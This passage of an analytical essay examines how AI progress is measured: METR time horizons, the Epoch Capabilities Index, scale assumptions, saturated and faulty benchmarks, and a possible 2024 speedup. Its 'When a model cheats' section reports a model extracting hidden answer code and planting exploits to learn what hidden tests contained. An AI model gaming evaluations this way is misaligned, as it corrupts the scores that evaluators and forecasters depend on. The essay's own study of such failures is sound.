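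There is also a bias in the other direction, because METR doesn't count people who tried a task and failed. Their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

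ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. But ErnestScribbler varied only how the human times were treated, and changing the task suite had already moved the doubling time since 2024 by nearly a fifth. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the trend.

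### When a model cheats

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

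| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures probably understates the model's skill, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for solving tasks it avoided. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

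METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because METR relied partly on the trend to assess the measurement, the result is a weak test of that trend.

### Does length measure difficulty?

Some critics reject the idea that time measures difficulty. Transcribing a year of clearly written shop receipts takes weeks but hardly any thought, while finding the flaw in a new proof might take the right mathematician an afternoon and be beyond everyone else. METR's requirement that a task can't split into independent parts excludes the receipts, but it doesn't solve the problem with the proof, where the hard part is having an idea and a short time mainly reflects the person's unusual ability.

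METR's notes include a result that supports this criticism. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer needs, and the notes describe the lack of correlation as unexplained.

Critics also argue that companies can raise their models' horizons without making the models more capable in general. Descriptions of many HCAST tasks are public, and developers already train heavily on programming and cybersecurity. Few tasks are near the limit of a model's ability, so solving one or two more can noticeably raise its horizon. METR's test with private tasks can detect whether a model has memorised the public ones, but not whether it was trained on thousands of similar problems. METR acknowledges in its notes that developers can train on any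 task a program can grade, which makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating how well models do on real work.

A third complaint, that the logistic curve produces the steady exponential trend almost automatically, seems wrong. METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, so the trend over time depends on when stronger models come out. If models didn't improve over the next three years, the same formula would give a flat line for that period.

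### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the method outside software and found that horizons differ widely between fields. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about 2 hours on the first software suite. But METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so the growth trend may generalize better than the horizon length.

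Work that calls for judgment is harder to include, because a program can't easily mark it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five capability tests covered conceptual arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

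OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal records that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, far below the working week reported for Astra. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in real research.

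Part of this gap may come from whose working time is counted. METR times people who are new to the project, and it warns that they probably take longer than someone who does similar work in their day-to-day job. A bug that takes a company's own engineer an hour could take a contractor most of a day, and METR's method would credit a model that fixes it with the contractor's time. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, an hour in those estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

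The measure's meaning becomes less clear at longer horizons. Most work that takes people months involves colleagues, but according to METR's notes, its tasks were all self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do a whole three-year project alone. Those would have very different consequences, and a forecaster can't tell from the definition of the time horizon which to expect.

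## Why equal steps on a scale need not mean equal progress

The ECI and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, but their charts look very different. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a nearly straight line. The longest time horizon, plotted in hours, stays close to zero for years and then rises steeply. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis concludes that the charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

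### Converting the index into hours

Ho and colleagues looked for a formula linking the two measures. They took models whose horizons METR had measured, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of them, and used the rest to check it. With the horizon $h$ in minutes and capability $C$ on the paper's original scale, the result is

$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

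| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement on its first suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

One chart shows a gain of 1.05 units where the other shows a nearly 50-fold increase. The fit is good, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually predict horizons less well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data.

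Epoch AI says that when the ECI launched, a 5-point gain on the public version of the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that relationship held, a steady rise in the index would mean exponential growth in the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

A reader replied to Lewis that the two measures express the same thing in different units. That is nearly right for predicting dates. In the formula, a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, corresponds to a capability of 3.74. At the paper's pace of 0.55 units a year, a model would reach that level two years after GPT-5. The same pace multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so going from 181 minutes to 167 hours also takes two years.

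Unlike switching from minutes to hours, switching from the ECI to hours makes equal steps unequal. The same gain on the ECI can take a model from one hour to two or from 100 hours to 200.

### The curve that sets the units

The ECI gets its units from its link function. Suppose four models score 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, a score of $s$ puts a model $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ units above the benchmark's difficulty. The step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units, and the step from 80% to 90% is 0.81, exactly twice as large.

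Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which those two steps are equal. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, the two models did almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line. So their data fit a second step twice as big as the first about as well as they fit two equal steps.

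IQ scores have the same weakness. A traditional IQ test ranks people and then spreads the ranks along a bell curve. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because of this scoring method.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the ECI. A different link function would change some of the gaps between similar models, but the broad rise would remain. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so a chart of ranks alone, which ignores the size of every gap, looks similar. He also expects that a different link function would still show that progress has sped up.

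Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess ratings moved from a bell curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, are still too noisy for a similar test.

### When each benchmark has its own curve

Lewis is more worried by the assumption that a single curve, once shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Suppose instead that each benchmark $b$ has its own rising curve $f_b$, so that a model with capability $C$ scores $f_b(C)$. Now replace every capability with $g(C)$, where $g$ is any function that always rises, and replace each curve with $f_b(g^{-1}(x))$. The predicted score is

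$$f_b\big(g^{-1}(g(C))\big) = f_b(C)$$

which is the same as before. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well have capabilities of 10, 100 and 1,000. More benchmark results wouldn't help, because both versions predict every score equally well. Only the order of the models is certain.

Mokken scaling, developed by the Dutch social scientist Robert Mokken, assumes that a more capable test-taker is at least as likely to succeed on each question as a less capable one. It doesn't assume a particular shape for the curves relating ability to the chance of success, so it can rank test-takers but can't measure how far apart they are.

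Assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve makes distances on the scale meaningful again, because a non-linear change of scale would generally give the benchmarks curves of different shapes. But there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks would all follow the same curve. Lewis notes that some benchmarks look less S-shaped than others in Epoch AI's own charts.

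How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Lewis suggests using simulations to find out how much the curves would have to differ to produce a false acceleration. Any claim about the pace of progress on the ECI would be doubtful if slight differences were enough, but fairly safe if it took differences much larger than any visible in the data.

### When every question has the same slope

A scale can also get meaningful units by assuming more. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which every question has the same slope. The odds of answering correctly are then

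$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{C-D}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $D$ is the question's difficulty. One extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.72 on every question, however hard it is. Elo ratings have the same property, because they use the same formula with different constants.

The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A one-unit gain multiplies the odds by 2.72 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by 7.39 on one with a slope of 2. To build a Rasch scale for AI, researchers would need benchmarks with nearly equal slopes.

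Even if they managed it, Lewis argues, the scale would measure only the odds of answering questions like those in the collection. A student who gets 90% on a maths exam has odds of 9 to 1, while one who gets 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The first student's odds are nine times better, but few teachers would call that student nine times better at maths.

Builders can have a precise unit for test performance or an order that may indicate something about ability, but neither method gives them a precise unit for ability.

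### Michell's challenge

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic objection to mental tests long before anyone applied these methods to AI. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argued that measuring something means finding how many times larger it is than a unit. That makes sense only if the attribute has a quantitative structure, which needs evidence. Michell accused psychologists of assuming this structure and going straight to building tests.

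Lengths add up, since two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. Nobody can lay one student's ability in maths end to end with another's, so evidence that ability adds up in the same way would have to be less direct. Michell thought researchers could look for it in how people's results are ordered across tasks. A Rasch model that fits well doesn't show that ability is a quantity, because the model assumes it is.

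Lewis describes a puzzle that Michell raised about such models. Suppose a test had ten perfect questions, each with an ability threshold above which every AI model answers correctly and below which every one fails. The test would rank the AI models without error, but the results couldn't show how far apart neighbouring thresholds were. Better questions would therefore eliminate the interval scale, which suggests that it was never a real feature of ability.

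Lewis tentatively suggests that questions on which success rises gradually with ability may carry more information than perfect ones, on which success jumps from 0% to 100%. A 70% success rate locates a model's ability more precisely than a simple pass does. This works only if the uncertainty comes from how ability works, not from ambiguous wording or luck.

### The case for treating the ECI as linear

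Epoch AI says that equal jumps in the ECI should be equally "impressive", but that other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, may not rise in proportion to the index. This is a narrower claim than critics sometimes suggest. Still, Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down, which requires a point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

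Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except when a benchmark was much too easy or too hard. Benchmark scores also tend to follow an S-shape as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) increases. This is good evidence for the general shape, but many slightly different curves would also fit the data.

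When Ho and colleagues extended their data to models from before 2023, the scores did not fit the "impressive" standard. GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times as large as the first, though many people had found the first more impressive. Lewis calculated that the second jump was about 30 times as large when measured in hours.

Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed GPT-5's advance less because many models came out between it and GPT-4. They also suspect that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if people's impressions are so easily swayed, they are weak evidence for or against the claim that equal steps on the scale mean equal progress.

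Training compute offers a check from outside the benchmarks. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Their estimates imply that ten times more compute added 0.41 units in the first Llama family and 0.46 in Llama 2, but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Extra compute may have helped the later models less, or each unit may represent a bigger improvement higher up the scale. With four models in each family, we can't tell these explanations apart.

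One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. If so, he mainly disagrees with people who cite the charts when arguing about whether AI progress has stalled.

### If hours were units of capability

The time horizon avoids many of these problems because an hour has a fixed length. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier essay, argues that most benchmark scores can rank models and mark milestones but can't show that progress is slowing or that AI is halfway to some goal. It applies this criticism less strongly to measures with natural units, such as time horizons or the profits an AI agent makes.

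Minutes are a natural unit of task length, but equal gains in minutes might not be equal gains in capability. Lewis tests this with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

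Measurement error could explain some of this, because Opus 4.6's horizon depends heavily on a few tasks. Lewis also notes that at 80% reliability the upgrade is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any steady exponential eventually gives the same result, because each doubling adds as much as the whole history before it. With a six-month doubling time, the latest seven months always add more than all the years before them.

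If ability were proportional to task length, a maths student would be many factors of ten ahead of a small child, since the student can do in seconds what takes the child many minutes, and can solve problems that would take the child years of study. An AI could then be 100 times better than the average physicist and still be far from able to discover general relativity.

These points don't invalidate the time horizon, but METR's data support only the claim that models can do tasks twice as long, not the claim that they are twice as capable.

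### Why task time may grow exponentially

Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how people work. On his account, the time $t$ that a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty $D$ and the person's ability $A$:

$$\log t = k(D - A)$$

Here $k$ is a constant. A model's 50% horizon is the length of the tasks whose difficulty matches its capability $C$, so $\log h = k(C - A)$. Suppose each step in difficulty triples the time people need, starting from one minute. A model that improves by one step a year will have horizons of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 minutes in successive years, even though its capability rises at a constant pace.

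Studies of human testing give this some support. The times people take on test questions tend to form a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's codebase. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular group of people. With a different group, all the times might double or halve, which would change every horizon but not the doubling time.

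Lewis also found that a model's horizon closely follows the plain percentage of METR's tasks it completes, with each doubling of the horizon matching a gain of about six percentage points. This makes sense if the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, because each doubling then adds a similar number of tasks that the model can complete.

Lewis's account is plausible, but it can't prove that capability really rises in a straight line. Difficulty has no natural unit, so someone could define it as proportional to time, and progress would again look exponential. Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either definition and considers the choice partly a matter of taste.

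### How scoring rules create sudden jumps

A related dispute began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

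Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a model steadily gets more digits right in arithmetic problems, a benchmark that gives credit only for perfect answers would show almost no progress and then a large jump, while one that counts correct digits would show a straight line. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that sharp jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic performance became gradual improvement when they gave partial credit. By choosing stricter scores, they also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

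Some jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error at predicting text fell below a certain point, even when the scoring was smooth. Later work by Schaeffer and others found that the choice of metric also affects how well researchers can predict benchmark performance from a model's scale.

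The smoother score is not always more useful. If the ten digits are a bank account number, getting nine right is of no use, so the customer sees a sudden improvement when the model gets all ten right. The gradual curve is still better for predicting when that improvement will come.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by asking whether a claim would still be true after any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order.

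| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Yes |
| The best model passed GPT-5's level in March | Yes |
| Open models are eight months behind the leaders | Yes |
| The median model improved this year | Yes |
| The average gain was larger this year than last | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
| Model A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C | No |
| AI is halfway to human level | No |

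The claim about open models, which anyone can download, still holds when the vertical axis is stretched, because the gap is measured in time. If the best open model has just reached the level that the best model overall reached eight months ago, stretching the axis moves both points to the same new height, and the lag is still eight months. A forecaster can even make a claim about a rate of change, such as that the lag has grown since last year, without needing equal units of capability.

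The same approach works with compute. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. This method requires little more than the order of the models, though the researchers had to decide which scores were close enough to count as a match. Their estimates of how much the required compute fell each year ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10. Compute was a sound unit, but there were too few models for a precise estimate.

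Treating capability as purely ordinal may be too strict, because people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no unit, though most people would agree that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland. Similar judgments about AI could rule out extreme changes of scale, such as one that made a minor update larger than the whole advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They are much less help in assessing a claim that progress has become 1.4 times faster, because mildly stretching the scale could create or remove a speedup of that size without making any gap look absurd.

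## How benchmarks change along with the models they test

A badly chosen scale could make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't, even if every model took the same tests. But the tests also change, partly in response to the models. Benchmark builders replace tests that have become too easy, and AI developers train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A line through several years of scores therefore reflects changes in both the models and the tests.

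### When the best models bunch together

A benchmark measures the best models less precisely well before it stops separating them. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, the score rises with capability at a rate proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A one-percentage-point change in score due to luck therefore shifts the capability estimate more than five times as far at 95% as at 50%.

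Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for bunching at the top of 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the best score on each with the fifth best, using the index

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

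The figure of nearly half depends partly on how the researchers counted questions. Longer tests have smaller standard errors, so to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 86%. The test's index is 0.86 if it counts as 20 questions, which makes it saturated, but only 0.05 if all 400 count, which does not. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order changed little. This change could lower the count of 29 saturated benchmarks but not raise it.

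The formula also ignores how high the scores are, so five models stuck at 20% would get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation rather than true saturation, because a better kind of model might still score higher, but they say the available data rarely let them tell the two apart.

New benchmarks are saturated nearly as often as old ones. Among 60 benchmarks, 43% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no apparent difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Tests written by experts, such as the original ARC-AGI, resisted saturation better than others of similar age, though ARC-AGI's top scores have since bunched together too.

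When a valid test is saturated, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum, those models have probably mastered the task. Forecasters still need a new test to track further progress.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Programmers had already fixed each bug, and a model succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with their fix. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them. In 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

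That correction didn't last. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

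That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and models at 80.9% would have had little room to improve. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model correctly recalled which software version had introduced an option that the tests required but the problem description didn't. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

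To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model reproduced such details of one task after seeing only its ID number. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this memorization raised scores, so nobody can simply subtract the effect. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because leaked answers can make rivals look better. But the audit also found memorization in OpenAI's own model, which makes that interest a less convincing reason to dismiss the findings.

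OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, announced the same switch for the center's AI dashboard. The new test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the old one had 500, all in Python. The best pass rate on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

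Models can pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the engineers left only 482 unchallenged, so it must have passed at least 105 of the challenged ones. Some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Others require unstated details, which a model might guess or have memorized. Faults can raise scores as well as lower them, and removing the bad tasks won't change every model's score by the same amount. A forecaster can't combine the old scores with the corrected ones without retesting the earlier models.

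### Harnesses and training targets

Scores can also rise on the same questions when the software around the model, called the harness, improves. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap reflects a change of harness, not a new model. On a chart of only the best scores, that change would look like progress in the model.

Ho and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they built the index behind the ECI. They left out models with software tuned to one benchmark, but many of their scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses. When a model had several results on the same benchmark, they kept the highest. If harnesses get better each year, they will raise newer models' scores more. Customers who get the same software will benefit from some of that gain, but it isn't all due to the model.

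Developers also choose which skills to train for. Ho and colleagues' comparison of publicised and ignored benchmarks might not detect the effect of this choice, because the ignored group also contained coding tests. If a company trained its models heavily on coding, scores could rise in both groups.

Benchmark builders look for tasks that distinguish current models from one another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that Epoch added nine benchmarks to its collection in the previous month, in areas such as cybersecurity and research-level physics, and then another 13. Seven of the latest additions are used to calculate the ECI. Epoch also built a test of whether models learn from experience when they replay a complex board game, and has seen little sign that they do.

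When a company improves its models' coding, benchmark builders have a reason to write harder coding tests, which then give the company a new target. As a result, an index can drift towards the skills that are improving fastest even if nobody cheats.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The best-known dispute over this drift concerns 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities of the leading models with two straight lines, using a program to find where the slope changed. The change came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the speedup was about 1.7 times and came in mid-2024. On the public ECI, Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

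METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, making growth 1.75 times as fast.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the idea on four series:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
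- an index built from WeirdML V2, on which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

The analysts tried eight kinds of curve on each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

Three of the four series had sped up. The best predictions for these came from one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the analysts couldn't identify a precise growth rate. A single straight line fitted best for the fourth series, WeirdML, but that series has only about a year of data from before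 reasoning models.

### A bend where two sets of tests meet

The bend in these charts could also come from a change in the tasks. Both the ECI and the time horizon combine older, easier tasks with newer, harder ones, and the leading models moved from the older tasks to the newer ones at around the time of the bend. If the newer tasks exaggerate the differences between models, both series would bend upwards even if the models had improved at a constant pace.

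Newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. In the ECI's calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. A steep slope does no harm if it is estimated correctly, because the formula allows for it. But the calculation includes a penalty that pulls slopes down, and without it the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones.

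If the true ratio is 2 and the index in effect uses 1.5, gaps between recent models would look about a third too large, since $2/1.5 \approx 1.33$. Correcting for this would reduce a speedup of 1.95 times to about 1.5. This is only a rough guide to how much the slopes could matter. The version without the penalty may be less accurate, because a few odd scores can produce extreme slopes when there is no penalty.

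The subjects that benchmarks cover changed as well. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. An index that includes more of these tests gives more weight to what the newest models do best, so it could rise faster even if the models' other abilities kept improving at their old pace.

A similar thing may have happened to the time horizon. METR's shortest tasks involve a single action, while longer ones need many correct steps in a row, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the success rate on the longer tasks. METR fits one curve across both kinds of task, so steady improvement could start to look faster once models had mastered the short ones. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete starts to climb faster at about 25%, which is roughly the point where they have completed the short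 tasks.

This explanation also accounts for the exception, WeirdML, which shows no acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it doesn't join older tests to newer ones. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers haven't focused on training models to work with so few attempts and no tools, and both explanations fit all four series.

### What reasoning models explain

Reasoning models clearly did raise scores. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as V3, which the company had released the month before. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI of 133.1 and R1 an ECI of 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. A stretched scale could exaggerate this gap, but it couldn't produce a gap between two models that performed equally well.

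Epoch AI also reports that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning models didn't improve at a steady pace, however, which complicates the comparison.

| Leading non-reasoning model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
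| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The best non-reasoning score rose by 1.4 points in the first 13 months and by 10 points in the next 11. So progress in models without reasoning also seems to have sped up, starting around April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Sharper tests or better training methods that helped both kinds of model could explain this. The slow start may also be partly a measurement error, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were near the bottom of that range, progress before April 2024 would have been several times faster than the table shows.

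The April date isn't strong evidence against reasoning models as a cause, because a fit made of two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump. Suppose progress ran at 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then continued at 15 points a year. The later line rises 7 points a year faster than the earlier one, so if extended backward it would meet the earlier line $3/7$ of a year before the jump, in April.

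Measuring how long each model held the record avoids the problem of scale, because stretching the scale can't change those durations. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. But leads also get shorter when more companies release models, or when one company releases its improvements in smaller steps, so shorter leads don't prove that capability is rising faster.

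A real speedup in maths and coding seems more likely than not, mainly because of direct comparisons such as the one between R1 and V3. It is much less certain that the pace of progress nearly doubled. The time horizon adds less support than it seems to, because joining different tests in a similar way could have distorted both series. Epoch AI itself warns that the speedup may not extend beyond maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

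A better test would give models from 2022 to 2026 the same new questions, with an even spread of difficulty and the same mix of subjects at every level. If the bend remained, the join between old and new benchmarks couldn't be the cause.

### Watching for the next acceleration

Some forecasters expect AI to start speeding up its own development and want to notice early. Ho and colleagues tested their method on invented data in which they knew the true pace of progress. If every model's progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the acceleration within two or three months. With eight times as much noise in the data, detection took about four times as long.

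The method also raised many false alarms. When the invented models improved at a constant pace, it indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof. Their threshold for an alarm was a doubling of the pace, so the 2024 result of 1.95 would have narrowly missed it.

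A false-alarm rate of 38% matters most when real accelerations are rare. If ten of 100 periods contained a real doubling, the method would wrongly flag about 34 of the 90 steady ones, so even if it caught all ten doublings, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. At the best false-alarm rate, 14%, just under half would be.

The rate of false alarms could be higher in practice. The invented benchmarks became harder at a steady pace, whereas real ones appear in bursts and test different subjects over time. Repeating the calculation after each big release also makes a false alarm more likely.

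Epoch AI's data fit a straight line from the bend in 2024 to the summer of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of a new speedup. But he warns against relying on one strong result, because it might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't keep repeating.

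METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled raises the same questions about measurement. Globaia reports that METR measured the trend with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found a faster pace than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't test those models, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. To rule out another bend in the trend caused by the tests, outsiders would need to know which benchmarks Anthropic added to its index over that period and how the older models score on them.

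## What scores say about economic effects

Even if none of the acceleration in 2024 came from changes in the tests, the scores alone would not show how much paid work AI will take over or speed up. To estimate that, forecasters would still have to work out what more people can do with the higher-scoring models, which benchmark builders seldom check.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The standard for evidence of validity was low, since a paper could meet it just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

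Taking test questions from a convenient source can cause problems that are easy to miss. AIME is a maths competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on those questions wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

### Code that passes the tests

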